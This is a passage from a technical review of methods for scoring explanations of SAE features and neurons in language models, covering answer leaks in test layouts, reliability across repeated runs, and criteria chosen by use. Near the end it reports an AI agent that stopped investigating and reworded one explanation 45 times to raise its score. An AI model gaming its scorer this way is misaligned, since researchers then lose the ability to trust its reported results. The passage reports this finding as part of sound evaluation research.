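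High faithfulness would not show how the model normally works either. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an intervention can change the output through a route the model does not otherwise use. They describe a direction with two parts, one that tracks a concept but is disconnected from the output, and one that affects the output but is normally inactive. Changing the activation along this direction transfers the signal from the first part to the second and changes the answer, so the experiment creates a connection that seems to have been there already.

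If a model has several ways to reach the same answer, removing a feature it uses may change nothing, and the feature can wrongly appear to have no role. This could explain some of the weak effects of single neurons.

SAE features need a further precaution because an SAE reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly. If a researcher replaces the real activations with an edited reconstruction, any change in the output could come from the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes. If *h* is the real state, *z* the list of feature activations, *z′* the edited list and *D* the decoder, the new state is

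$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

This removes the error as a cause, but the new state may still be one the model would never reach by itself. Comparisons with random edits of the same size and with activations from real text help rule out other causes.

### One explanation or two?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should cover both a feature's inputs and its effect. They compared the two kinds of explanation by hand for 100 SAE features and sorted the pairs into four groups:

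- In 41% of cases, the explanations were similar.
- In 23%, they described different aspects that made more sense together, as with the war feature.
- In another 23%, the output-based explanation was a more general version of the input-based one.
- In the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation.

All of these features had explanations that passed both tests, so the shares may differ for features that are harder to explain. Still, a single phrase seems enough to describe both what activates a feature and what it does in many cases, though some features would need two.

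The two descriptions are also arguably separate claims. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a description of inputs predicts which texts activate a feature, while a description of effects predicts what the feature contributes to the model's writing. Evidence for one does not establish the other. Paulo and colleagues add that to describe a feature's inputs, an explainer may have to work out much of the computation that leads up to it, but the effect can be a simple pattern in the output. A feature could therefore have a reliable description of its effect but none of its inputs.

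Gur-Arieh and colleagues found no single format that was best on both the input and output tests. Placing separately written explanations side by side gave the best results on the output test. Having a language model merge those explanations into one coherent summary gave worse results on both tests than leaving them separate. On the input test, giving the explainer all the raw evidence at once generally worked better.

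Labelling which part of an explanation describes the feature's input and which describes its output would also make the tests fairer. A model asked to write activating texts from the explanation "business competition and war" might write about battles, which would lower the explanation's clarity score even though both halves are true. The explanation "Fires on texts about business competition; makes words about war more likely" avoids this confusion, and a researcher can use the first half for the input test and the second for the output test.

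## Does a high score show that the explanation is right?

A high score counts in favour of an explanation only if a wrong explanation of the same feature would have scored lower. A wrong explanation can also score high if the software that builds the test gives away the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports simple rules that get most test items right without using the explanation or even the words of the text.

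### Answers in the layout

The clearest case is fuzzing, in which a scorer judges whether the marked tokens in a text fit the explanation. Chen analysed 1,001 past fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random SAE features in GPT-2 small. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B did almost all the scoring. A typical test has 20 texts on which the feature fires and 5 on which it doesn't.

Neuronpedia's software cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the strongest activation. In 91.3% of these texts, the strongest activation is on the ninth token, so the middle token is marked. In texts where the feature doesn't activate, the software picks the tokens to mark at random, but it restarts its random number generator from the same point each time, so the marks fall in the same places in every text and almost never in the middle. A rule that answers yes whenever the middle token is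 marked gets a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models averaged 0.838.

The silent texts also have more marks than the activating texts, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9. The software bases the number of marks in the silent texts on all the tokens where the feature fires, but in the activating texts it marks only tokens with at least 0.3 of the maximum activation. A rule that only counts marks scores 0.969.

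Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the marks in the silent texts were actually at random positions, they would fall on the middle token about a fifth of the time (3.6/17). The middle-token rule would then score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 tests, which is no clear advantage. The counting rule doesn't have this problem because it ignores positions.

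Other test sets have different clues:

| Test items | What the rule checks | Rule | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Whether the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| EleutherAI's current software | Whether one fixed position has a mark | 0.978 | – |

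The Gemma texts are longer and don't centre the activation, so the middle-token rule scores only 0.552 on them. This result covers just 12 features. EleutherAI's Delphi software always marks the same position in silent texts but rarely marks it in activating ones. Chen also found that Delphi shows the explainer 10 of the 50 texts it later uses to test the explanation.

Detection tests have no marks, so none of these rules apply to them. Paulo and colleagues' detection test also passed a more direct check, in which explanations assigned to features at random scored close to chance.

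### Did the scorers use the clues?

Even if a rule scores higher than a language model, the model may not have been following it. Chen looked at how three scorers handled the few items on which the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, 16 per scorer. Each accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating texts with no mark in the middle and rejected all 5 silent texts that had one there, so they don't seem to have relied on this clue. They may have partly used the number of marks, because they tended to do better on features where the counting rule did better (rank correlations of about 0.3), but Chen leaves the question open.

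The risk is greater for a scorer trained on such items. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a feature, using Neuronpedia's stored texts and explanations. On new features, its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the real activations. A copy trained without explanations reached 0.438, which is 83% as high. On ordinary text, where the strongest activation could be anywhere, the first model's correlation fell to 0.193.

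Transluce also fine-tuned its simulator on texts selected by activation. These texts differ from Neuronpedia's and may not contain the same clues, but training a copy of the simulator without explanations would show how much of its performance depends on having them.

### Finding the text or finding the token

In OpenAI's simulation data, each neuron's test set lists the five most strongly activating texts first. Chen tried a rule that predicts an activation of 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for every other token. Across 400 neurons, the rule had an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. This shows that a predictor can get a fairly good score using only information about which texts activate a neuron, without any about which tokens do. GPT-4 can't have used this rule, because its input didn't reveal the order of the texts.

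Suppose a test has two texts of ten tokens each, and the feature fires once, on "stop" in the first text. Predicting 1 for all ten tokens of the first text and 0 for all ten of the second gives a correlation of 0.23, even though nine of the ten positive predictions are wrong.

Chen splits the simulation score into a part from differences between texts and a part from differences within them:

$$r = \eta\,\hat{\eta}\,r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat{\eta}^2)}\;r_w$$

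*r_w* is the correlation between the tokens' real and predicted activations, each measured relative to its average over the text. It measures how well the simulator picks out tokens within a text. *r_b* is the correlation between the texts' average real activations and their average predicted ones, with longer texts counting for more. *η²* is the share of the variance in the real activations that lies between texts, and *η̂²* is the same share for the predictions.

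In the example, the predictions don't vary within a text, so *η̂* is 1 and the second term is zero. Because *r_b* is also 1, the score equals *η*, which is 0.23. No predictor that gives every token in a text the same value can score higher than *η*.

On OpenAI's data, *η* averages 0.288, so a simulator given only each text's average activation would score much higher than GPT-4. Putting Chen's average values into the formula gives contributions to GPT-4's score of about 0.13 from differences within texts and 0.02 from differences between them. This estimate is rough, because the formula applies to each neuron separately, but it suggests that GPT-4 scored mostly by picking out tokens.

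Chen also gave the same explanations and texts to Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197, which is 0.037 higher than GPT-4. Differences between texts accounted for 0.027 of this lead, so Jev was better mainly at telling which texts activate a neuron.

### Texts cut at random

Chen's strongest evidence for simulation comes from a new test set. It covers 49 features, with about ten 64-token passages of ordinary web text for each. Half of the passages activate the feature, with the strongest activation at a random position. A rule that always predicts the same position scores at most 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the correct explanations and 0.013 after Chen shuffled them among the features. Most of the 0.331 came from predicting how activation varies within a passage. Llama 3.1 8B, prompted in the same way as OpenAI's simulator, scored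 0.194 with the correct explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

Both scorers were clearly using the explanations, and the explanations contained information about the features. The shuffled control can't show more than that, because an explanation that is too broad or too narrow will also score higher than one written for an unrelated feature.

Clues in the layout matter less if they raise every feature's score by about the same amount. Jev's average was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's centred texts, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower on the new ones. But the features ranked similarly on both sets, with a rank correlation of 0.732. In a planned test, Chen found no evidence that the centred scores followed the layout more closely than they followed the scores on the new texts.

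This is weak reassurance, since the test could have missed a moderate effect. On artificial data, it detected a problem only when the layout had a weight of at least 0.6 in the scores. The two sets also differ in text length and the share of silent texts, so the drop in the average isn't due to the layout alone.

Best-of-*k* selection makes a finer comparison, between explanations of the same feature. Most of the 49 features had two explanations on Neuronpedia. For 36 features, the explanation that scored higher on the centred texts also scored higher on the new ones. But the top-scoring explanation differed between two halves of the same set in 25% to 31% of cases, about as often as it differed between the two sets. Ten texts per feature were too few to tell which explanation was better, with or without clues.

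### Scores for an untrained model

Another control keeps the explaining method the same but changes the model being explained. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on versions of these models with random parameters. Some of these versions had learned nothing about language, and others kept only the trained models' input and output tables. Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations.

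For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. Detection gave similar results. In the smaller models, the trained version scored more clearly above the random one, so the claim in the paper's title doesn't hold equally for every model.

A language model starts by looking up an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that is the same every time the token appears. The random models' high scores depended on this consistency. In a further version, Heap and colleagues replaced the embeddings with new random numbers each time a token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

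They suggest two explanations, which could both be true. Each word appears in only a small share of passages, so text already has a structure that SAEs can recover. Random layers may preserve this structure, and they may also sharpen it. Experiments with toy networks showed that both are possible, but did not settle which matters more.

An explanation of a feature can be correct even if the model is untrained. In one untrained model, a feature's three strongest examples all contained the word "trainers". "Fires on the word 'trainers'" could be an accurate description of that feature and deserve a high score. Whether an explanation is right is therefore a separate question from whether the model learned the feature or uses it for anything, and a high score doesn't show that it did either.

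Poor explanations may also have narrowed the gap. Another random feature activates on the token "lat" in all three of its strongest examples, but its explanation is "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts". If the explainer describes the trained model's more complex features just as vaguely, those features' scores will understate how much the model has learned.

The features of the trained and random models did differ. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but in the random models most features stayed tied to one or a few. Features in the random models that responded to more varied tokens also tended to score lower. Some features in the trained models responded to varied tokens and still scored well, and these are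 better evidence of learned concepts than a high average score.

The results also suggest that the scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, did not rely on clues in the layout. Heap and colleagues used EleutherAI's software, so their fuzzing tests probably contained clues like those Chen found. If the scorer had relied on them, it should have scored well on the version with random embeddings too.

### Checking the metrics with wrong labels

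A wrong explanation can get a high score even from a scorer that reads every explanation correctly, if the metric doesn't penalise the explanation's errors. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics by corrupting correct labels of which inputs show a concept. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The extra-labels test labels random inputs as positive until the number of positives has doubled, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. A metric passes a test if its score falls by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of neurons.

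These are the results for real neurons and other units in image and language models. The second column gives the closest match among the scores discussed so far, though those scores also sample their texts differently:

| Metric | Closest score | Falls with missing labels | Falls with extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs equally likely | Simulation on random text | 99% | 100% |
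| Correlation, top-and-random set | OpenAI's simulation score | 88% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | Detection | 99% | 54% |
| AUROC, with activation predicting the concept | Responsiveness, clarity | 53% | 100% |
| Average precision, with activation predicting the concept | Purity | 99% | 96% |

The first two rows use the same formula on different samples, so comparing them gives direct evidence that the simulation score does not penalize broad explanations because of the sample it uses. Oikarinen and colleagues call the last row's result inconclusive because that metric narrowly failed a version of the extra-labels test with simulated neurons.

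Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a feature fires on one text in 1,000, and an explanation matches all of those texts and an equal number of others. The explanation's balanced accuracy is still 0.9995, but its correlation over all texts is only about 0.71.

Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories, because random errors in labels may seem unlike the errors in real explanations. For example, they replaced a type of animal with a larger group that includes it. The results were nearly the same.

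One test of the metrics used neurons whose correct explanation is known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron represents one category. A good metric should give every correct pairing of neuron and explanation a higher score than every incorrect one. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation over all inputs scored 0.88, balanced accuracy scored 0.80, and correlation on a set of top-activating and random inputs scored 0.66.

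Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. They don't check whether a language model would label the texts correctly, and they don't detect clues in the layout. For example, correlation passes both tests, but on Neuronpedia's centred texts a simulator that always predicts the middle token gets an average correlation of 0.73.

### Testing the feature without an explanation

A low score can mean that the explanation is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025) separate these possibilities in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* by testing the feature without an explanation. In their intruder test, a person or model sees five short texts and has to pick the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four activate it with similar strength. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

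The authors took the test themselves on 56 features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the activating texts came from the strongest tenth of activations. Their accuracy was below 30% on about one in seven features, so some features seem to lack a pattern that people can see.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its accuracy on each feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human results. People usually did better than the model, which Paulo and Belrose take as a sign that the model isn't relying on complicated patterns that people can't see. The agreement is encouraging, but the human results come from only two people, both unusually knowledgeable about the subject.

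Paulo and Belrose also tried a version that takes less compute, which measures whether an embedding model places a feature's activating texts close together. Its results were often close to chance and agreed much less with the human results (a correlation of 0.48). The researchers suspect that the embedding model gives too little weight to the activating token.

The intruder test can help interpret a low detection score, although it can't grade an explanation. If people and models easily find the intruder, the feature has a pattern that the explanation probably fails to convey. If they can't, rewriting the explanation may not help.

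### Human ratings beyond the strongest activations

OpenAI found that people prefer higher-scoring explanations, but agreement with people is useful only if those people see enough of a neuron's behaviour. In many studies, raters see only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, and Oikarinen and colleagues prove that this method measures only recall.

A better study would ask people to label inputs from the whole range of activations and then compute a correlation. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that labelling a full set of images for one explanation would cost about $600 with three raters per image. They reduce the cost by choosing the most informative images. The image-matching model SigLIP first guesses which images fit the explanation. If *ā* is an image's activation and *c̄* is SigLIP's guess, both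 measured as distances from their averages in standard deviations, the chance of choosing the image is roughly proportional to

$$|\bar{a} \times \bar{c}|$$

The sampling favours images that strongly activate the neuron and seem to show the concept. The calculation then gives less weight to images that were more likely to be chosen, so the sampling doesn't bias the result on average.

Raters also make mistakes, which matter most for rare concepts. In a small trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, about 13% of the ratings were wrong. If 10 of 10,000 images show a lizard, a rater with this error rate will correctly label about 9 of them and wrongly label about 1,300 other images as lizards. A majority vote among three raters reduces the errors but still counts a label as certain when only two raters agree.

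Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present. For a concept that appears in 1% of images, the probability is 75% if all three raters say yes and 6% if only two do.

The 2026 version of *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, estimates that choosing images this way reduces the number needed about 13-fold and that the Bayesian method reduces the ratings needed per image about threefold. Together they reduce the total number of ratings by a factor of about 40.

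The earlier version found that *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* produced the best explanations overall, ahead of newer methods that use language models. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, so it can cover several meanings at once. Raters who saw only the strongest activations would have had little reason to reward an explanation for covering several meanings.

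The study covers only image models. For text, an embedding model could replace SigLIP for choosing what to label, but it would work poorly for features that depend on a single word.

### Functions with known descriptions

Researchers can make sure they know the right answer by building the thing to be explained. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 functions with known descriptions. Some are mathematical formulas or operations on strings of letters. Others use a language model to imitate a neuron, for example by returning a high number for words related to plants. Some imitate a polysemantic neuron by responding to either of two unrelated topics, and others have exceptions, such as a function that returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia.

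An explainer can test a function on inputs but can't look inside it. The best explainer, a language model that chose its own inputs and revised its description as it went, still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The descriptions often captured a function's general behaviour but missed local details, much as the description "the word stop" leaves out the words before it.

The failure rate comes from 2023 models and is weak evidence about current ones. The approach is still useful because it can test scoring methods as well as explainers. In one of FIND's own tests, a language model reads a description and picks which of three input-output pairs it matches, where one pair comes from the function and two come from other functions. "Returns the capital of a country" would match "Germany, Berlin" whether or not the description mentioned the function's exception for Asia, so this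 test can miss the omission. Because the true description is known, a researcher can find such mistakes directly.

However, simulated neurons and formulas are simpler than most features in a language model. A score that correctly ranks descriptions of them could still fail on a feature with many weak, irregular activations.

### When experts score below the software

A comparison by Parkhamchuk and Payne raises the opposite possibility, that a good explanation can get a low score. They tested three explainers on SAE features from Gemma 2 2B. The first, EleutherAI's Delphi, follows the usual procedure. The second, an AI agent, could also test sentences it wrote, change the feature's activation and revise its explanation. The third was a group of human interpretability researchers, who used Neuronpedia to try prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the explanations for Delphi and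 the agent, and scored all three sets.

These are the average scores on 27 features:

| Explainer | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The human experts' explanations scored highest on only one feature. Parkhamchuk and Payne argue that these explanations were nevertheless better, because they covered weak activations and edge cases, described effects on the output and set clear limits. They think the scorer had trouble applying these more detailed explanations.

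Delphi's explanation of one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation, which named "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Any text that contains "so far" fits both explanations, so a scorer using the human one should accept every activating text that it accepts using Delphi's. The two extra phrases could lower the score only by matching texts that don't activate the feature, and few random texts contain them. A scorer that applied both explanations correctly would therefore have given them similar scores. The gap most likely comes from the scorer, or from wording that confused it, rather than from a mistake about the feature.

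Another human-written explanation described grammatical words used in unusual ways. It had seemed accurate when tested by hand, but it scored 30.5% on detection, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The scorer must therefore have matched the explanation to texts that don't activate the feature more often than to texts that do. The scorer may have misunderstood what counts as unusual, but the published result doesn't rule out that the explanation itself was misleading.

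For a third feature, the expert wrote that it anticipates a next word related to applications. This explanation scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Here the scores fairly measure how well each explanation predicts activation, but the expert was describing the feature's effect on the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better described this way.

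The experts also had a disadvantage unrelated to accuracy, because they wrote for human readers, while the agent could check its scores and revise. Transluce's human expert, who could also revise to raise the score, came much closer to the automated explanations. Haiku was both explainer and scorer, which may have favoured explanations worded in its own style. Chen found that in the current software, Delphi's explainer sees some of the test texts. If it also saw them in this comparison, Delphi might have gained a further advantage.

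None of this shows that the experts' explanations were better overall. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged them by criteria they had set themselves, and no independent group tested whether people could predict activations more accurately with the experts' explanations. If an explanation has too many conditions for a capable language model to apply, a person may also find it hard to use.

Parkhamchuk and Payne see the results as weak evidence that scores have a ceiling, because some SAE features have no clean meaning to describe. This is plausible for features whose activation is spread over many different tokens, on which even the best explanations averaged only 77%. But the experts' low scores don't support it, because a ceiling would explain why nobody scores higher than Delphi but not why people score much lower.

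A simple script also outscored both Delphi and the full agent by trying several styles of explanation and keeping the highest-scoring one. Scores could therefore still be improved, but Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that their methods were learning to exploit the scorer instead of writing better explanations. On one feature, the agent stopped investigating and reworded its explanation 45 times to try to gain two points.

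## How should explanations be evaluated and reported?

An evaluation is useful only if someone who repeats it gets roughly the same result. A score can depend on the collection of texts used, which texts are sampled from it, which model writes the explanation and how the explanation is worded. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied these factors one at a time to find out how much each matters.

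### Do the scores repeat?

One study scored explanations of SAE features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B (a Swiss multilingual model) on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. It used text from the Pile, C4 (another set of web pages), Wikipedia and GitHub code. In each of five rounds, the study randomly drew 10 of the 100 texts that activate a feature most strongly, had a model write an explanation from them, and scored it. Gemini Flash, a small Google model, did all the scoring. It also wrote the explanations and three paraphrases of each, and GPT-4o mini served as the alternative explainer.

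Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance is how much features differ from each other in their typical scores, and the second is how much one feature's score changes from one repetition to the next. If both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC is 0.5. An ICC of 1 means that repeating the test changes nothing, and 0 means that a score reveals nothing lasting about its feature. By convention, anything below 0.5 is poor and anything from 0.75 is good. In this table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

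| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection is the most stable score overall, though not across draws. Fuzzing is unreliable even when only the wording of the explanation changes. A low ICC across collections is partly legitimate, because a feature for legal language may rarely activate on computer code. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

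The features that scored highest also changed from draw to draw. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another no more than two random lists of ten would, which is 0.4 features on average when choosing from about 240. Fuzzing had the most overlap, with two or three features in common. When only the wording changed, the top-ten lists for detection shared about nine features.

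According to the paper's text, the random draw accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, and the SAE's architecture for less than 7%. The paper's detailed table gives 50% and 2%. By both sets of figures, the draw mattered far more than the choice between three kinds of SAE. The five shares in the table add up to about 100%, which leaves nothing for lasting differences between features, so the shares show only how large these sources of variation are relative to each other.

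Most of the instability seems to come from the test texts, not from changes in the explanation. In every draw, one Pythia feature got nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Three of the published wordings are identical, yet their simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. Checking that an explainer writes similar explanations each time is therefore a poor test of whether their scores will agree.

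### How far to trust these results

Part of the variation between draws looks like an artefact. In the five draws, the average simulation score over all features was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus. With this many features, luck in picking texts for each one would move the averages by only about 0.02, and not in the same pattern for two unrelated models. Something must have changed for all features at once. A fixed random seed could cause this by picking texts at the same ranks for every feature.

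This shift inflates the share of variance that comes from the draw, but it doesn't explain why the rankings change, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that removing the shift would raise the simulation ICC to only about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus.

The tests were also small. Detection used 10 activating and 10 silent texts, so changing one answer moves the score by 0.05, about the standard deviation of the features' scores within a draw. If a scorer classifies three quarters of each kind correctly in the long run, its score on 20 texts has a margin of error of about 0.19. With the 200 texts that Paulo and colleagues used, the margin would be 0.06.

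The fuzzing result may not apply to other versions of the test. Average fuzzing scores here were between 0.51 and 0.57, and scores that close to chance are mostly noise. In a study by Paulo and colleagues, fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than any other score did, with a rank correlation of 0.69. Noise limits how well a score can correlate with anything else. A score with a reliability of 0.25 can reach a correlation of only about √0.25 = 0.5, so their version of fuzzing must have been more reliable than that.

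The printed prompts are another reason for caution. The simulation prompt has instructions to give one number per text instead of one per token, and the detection prompt has a question about mislabelled tokens, although no tokens in the texts are marked. The paper also describes both the explainer's examples and the detection test's activating texts as a feature's ten strongest, so the two sets may have overlapped.

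Van der Ben and colleagues studied one layer in each of two models, with 100 to 267 features per condition and a single scorer. They state that they measured reliability, not validity. A scorer that always gave an explanation the same wrong score would have a perfect ICC. Even so, the results are a good reason not to compare scores from different papers or pick a few "best" features from a single run.

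### The Stability Check and the checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose running a test, the Stability Check, before interpreting any difference in scores. The researcher repeats the whole evaluation several times, changing only one thing, by default the random draw. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lists of top features overlap at least twice as much as random lists would. None of the four scores would have met both conditions on either model when the random draw changed.

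Writing and scoring five explanations for each of 239 Pythia features took 5,970 calls to a language model and about six hours. Each explanation took one call to write and four to score.

If a score fails, averaging over more draws can help. The standard formula for the reliability of an average over *m* repetitions is

$$R_m = \frac{m \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (m-1) \cdot \text{ICC}}$$

The detection score had an ICC of 0.18 on Pythia and would need 5 draws to reach a reliability of 0.5. On Apertus, its ICC was 0.07 and it would need 14 draws. More draws would not make a score with an ICC of zero reliable.

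The threshold of 0.5 makes sense for picking individual features. It is too strict for comparing the averages of two SAEs, because independent errors largely cancel over hundreds of features. Errors don't cancel if a draw shifts every score in the same direction, so a comparison of averages still needs more than one draw.

The second proposal, the Minimum Reporting Checklist, has five entries:

- the name, size and subject matter of the text collection
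- the number of activating examples and how the researcher selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the explainer's name and version
- at least one measure of stability

The list is short enough that people might use it, but it leaves out the scorer. Paulo and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B for the same explanations, so a simulation score is hard to interpret without the scorer's name. The prompts, the source of the silent texts and the number of candidates per feature belong on the list for similar reasons. Researchers should also publish each test item exactly as the scorer saw it, so that others don't have to reconstruct the items, as Chen had to with Neuronpedia's marks.

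### Choosing criteria by use

Puri and colleagues consider clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness to be jointly necessary and sufficient for judging how well an explanation fits its feature. Some of these criteria matter much more than others for a particular use.

Someone who searches for "deception" in a database of feature explanations most needs each explanation to cover everything its feature responds to. If a feature responds to both deception and card games but its explanation mentions only card games, the search will miss it. An explanation that is too broad does less harm, since it only adds a result that the searcher can inspect and reject. The relevant tests are therefore those that penalise missing meanings, such as detection with texts from the whole activation range, rather than clarity.

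Monitoring is different because nobody inspects the texts that the feature doesn't fire on. Suppose a company uses a feature as an alarm for messages about making weapons, which make up one in 10,000 messages. If the feature fires on 90% of these and on 1% of all others, always with the same strength, its responsiveness is 0.89, but about 99% of its alarms are false. The company needs to know how many misses and false alarms there are at the threshold it will use, on messages like the ones it receives. FADE's purity can't provide this because it is computed on a sample with far more strongly activating sentences than ordinary text has.

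Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for different claims about SAE features, and their table supports this distinction. For a claim that a feature predicts something, strong evidence includes tests on new kinds of data and checks for leaked answers. They also recommend comparing the feature with a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the subject model's activations with the same labels. If the probe raises fewer false alarms, the company has no reason to use the feature, however good its explanation is.

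For steering, faithfulness matters most, and even a perfect description of the activating texts may not help. But faithfulness alone isn't enough, because FADE would also give a high score to a model that repeats one word. According to the same table, evaluations should also compare steering with other ways of controlling the model, and measure side effects and how long the change lasts.

For claims about what a feature responds to, the strongest grade requires testing with hard negatives and counterexamples. Claiming that a feature means deception, rather than that it often fires on lies, requires evidence of both coverage and precision. In label-corruption tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, the formula for detection reliably penalised explanations that were too narrow, and the formula for responsiveness reliably penalised those that were too broad, which suggests using the two scores together.

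### Combining several criteria

Reporting every score separately, as a profile, keeps all the information. SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, takes a similar approach, and according to van der Ben and colleagues, its developers found that their measures can't be reduced to one number. But a profile doesn't show which explanation is better when the scores disagree, and researchers can decide after seeing the scores which one matters most. Naming the main criterion in advance fixes the second problem.

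A weighted mean always produces a ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights. FADE's published averages for four explaining methods are a good example. With equal weights on the four criteria, MaxAct\* has a mean of 0.56 and the unembedding word lists have 0.48. MaxAct\* is ahead on clarity, responsiveness and purity, with an average of 0.68 on those three against 0.547, while the word lists lead on faithfulness by 0.29 to 0.21. If faithfulness has weight *w* and the other three share the rest equally, the two methods tie when

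$$0.133\,(1 - w) = 0.08\,w$$

This gives *w* = 0.625. Someone who cares mainly about steering could reasonably give faithfulness more weight than that, and would then prefer the word lists.

The tipping point is also less exact than it looks. With the lower faithfulness of 0.17 that Puri and colleagues also report for MaxAct\*, it moves to 0.53. It also depends on how the criteria are scaled. Faithfulness varies by only 0.08 among the four methods and clarity by 0.19, so equal weights give clarity more influence. If each criterion is rescaled so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, the tipping point is 0.45. Reports of a weighted mean should therefore give the range of weights for which the conclusion holds.

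Setting a minimum for each criterion prevents a high score on one from hiding a failure on another. This suits monitoring, where a low false-alarm rate can't make up for missing most of the dangerous messages. The minimum has to apply to each feature rather than to the average across features. A method that scores 1 on half its features and 0 on the rest has the same average as a method that scores 0.5 on every feature. With a minimum of 0.5, only half of the first method's explanations pass, while all of the second's do.

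Minimums can also show that no available method is good enough. If a user requires an average clarity of 0.5 and an average faithfulness of 0.25, MaxAct\* fails the faithfulness requirement and the word lists fail the clarity requirement. It is probably better to write separate explanations of the feature's input and output, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results suggest, than to lower the minimums.

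A Pareto comparison needs neither weights nor minimums. It rules out a method only if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. MaxAct\* rules out Neuronpedia's labels and the TF-IDF word lists because it ties with them on faithfulness and scores better on every other criterion. The unembedding lists remain because they score higher than MaxAct\* on faithfulness. The choice between these two remaining methods depends on what the user needs.

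Small random differences can mislead a Pareto comparison. If two methods are equally good and their errors on four criteria are independent, one will still beat the other on all four in one out of eight comparisons. A lead of 0.01 on a single criterion can just as easily keep a method from counting as dominated when it is much worse on the rest. Treating differences within the margin of error as ties avoids most of these mistakes.

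For most purposes, a sensible order is to apply the minimum scores that the intended use requires, discard any method that is Pareto-dominated by another, and report the remaining methods' scores on every criterion. A weighted mean is worth calculating only when someone can justify the weights.

### Setting up the final test

Before writing any explanations, a researcher should set aside texts, a scorer and a criterion for the final test, and use none of them to select or train anything. Testing on new texts removes the gain from lucky selection, which added about 0.04 to Transluce's scores. A new scorer exposes wording that raises scores only with the old one. A new criterion can reveal a weakness that the optimised score does not measure, as purity did for Transluce's explanations.

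Researchers have tested all three, but not together in a controlled comparison. Transluce used new texts and a second simulator but kept the same criterion. FADE added new criteria but also changed the kind of text.

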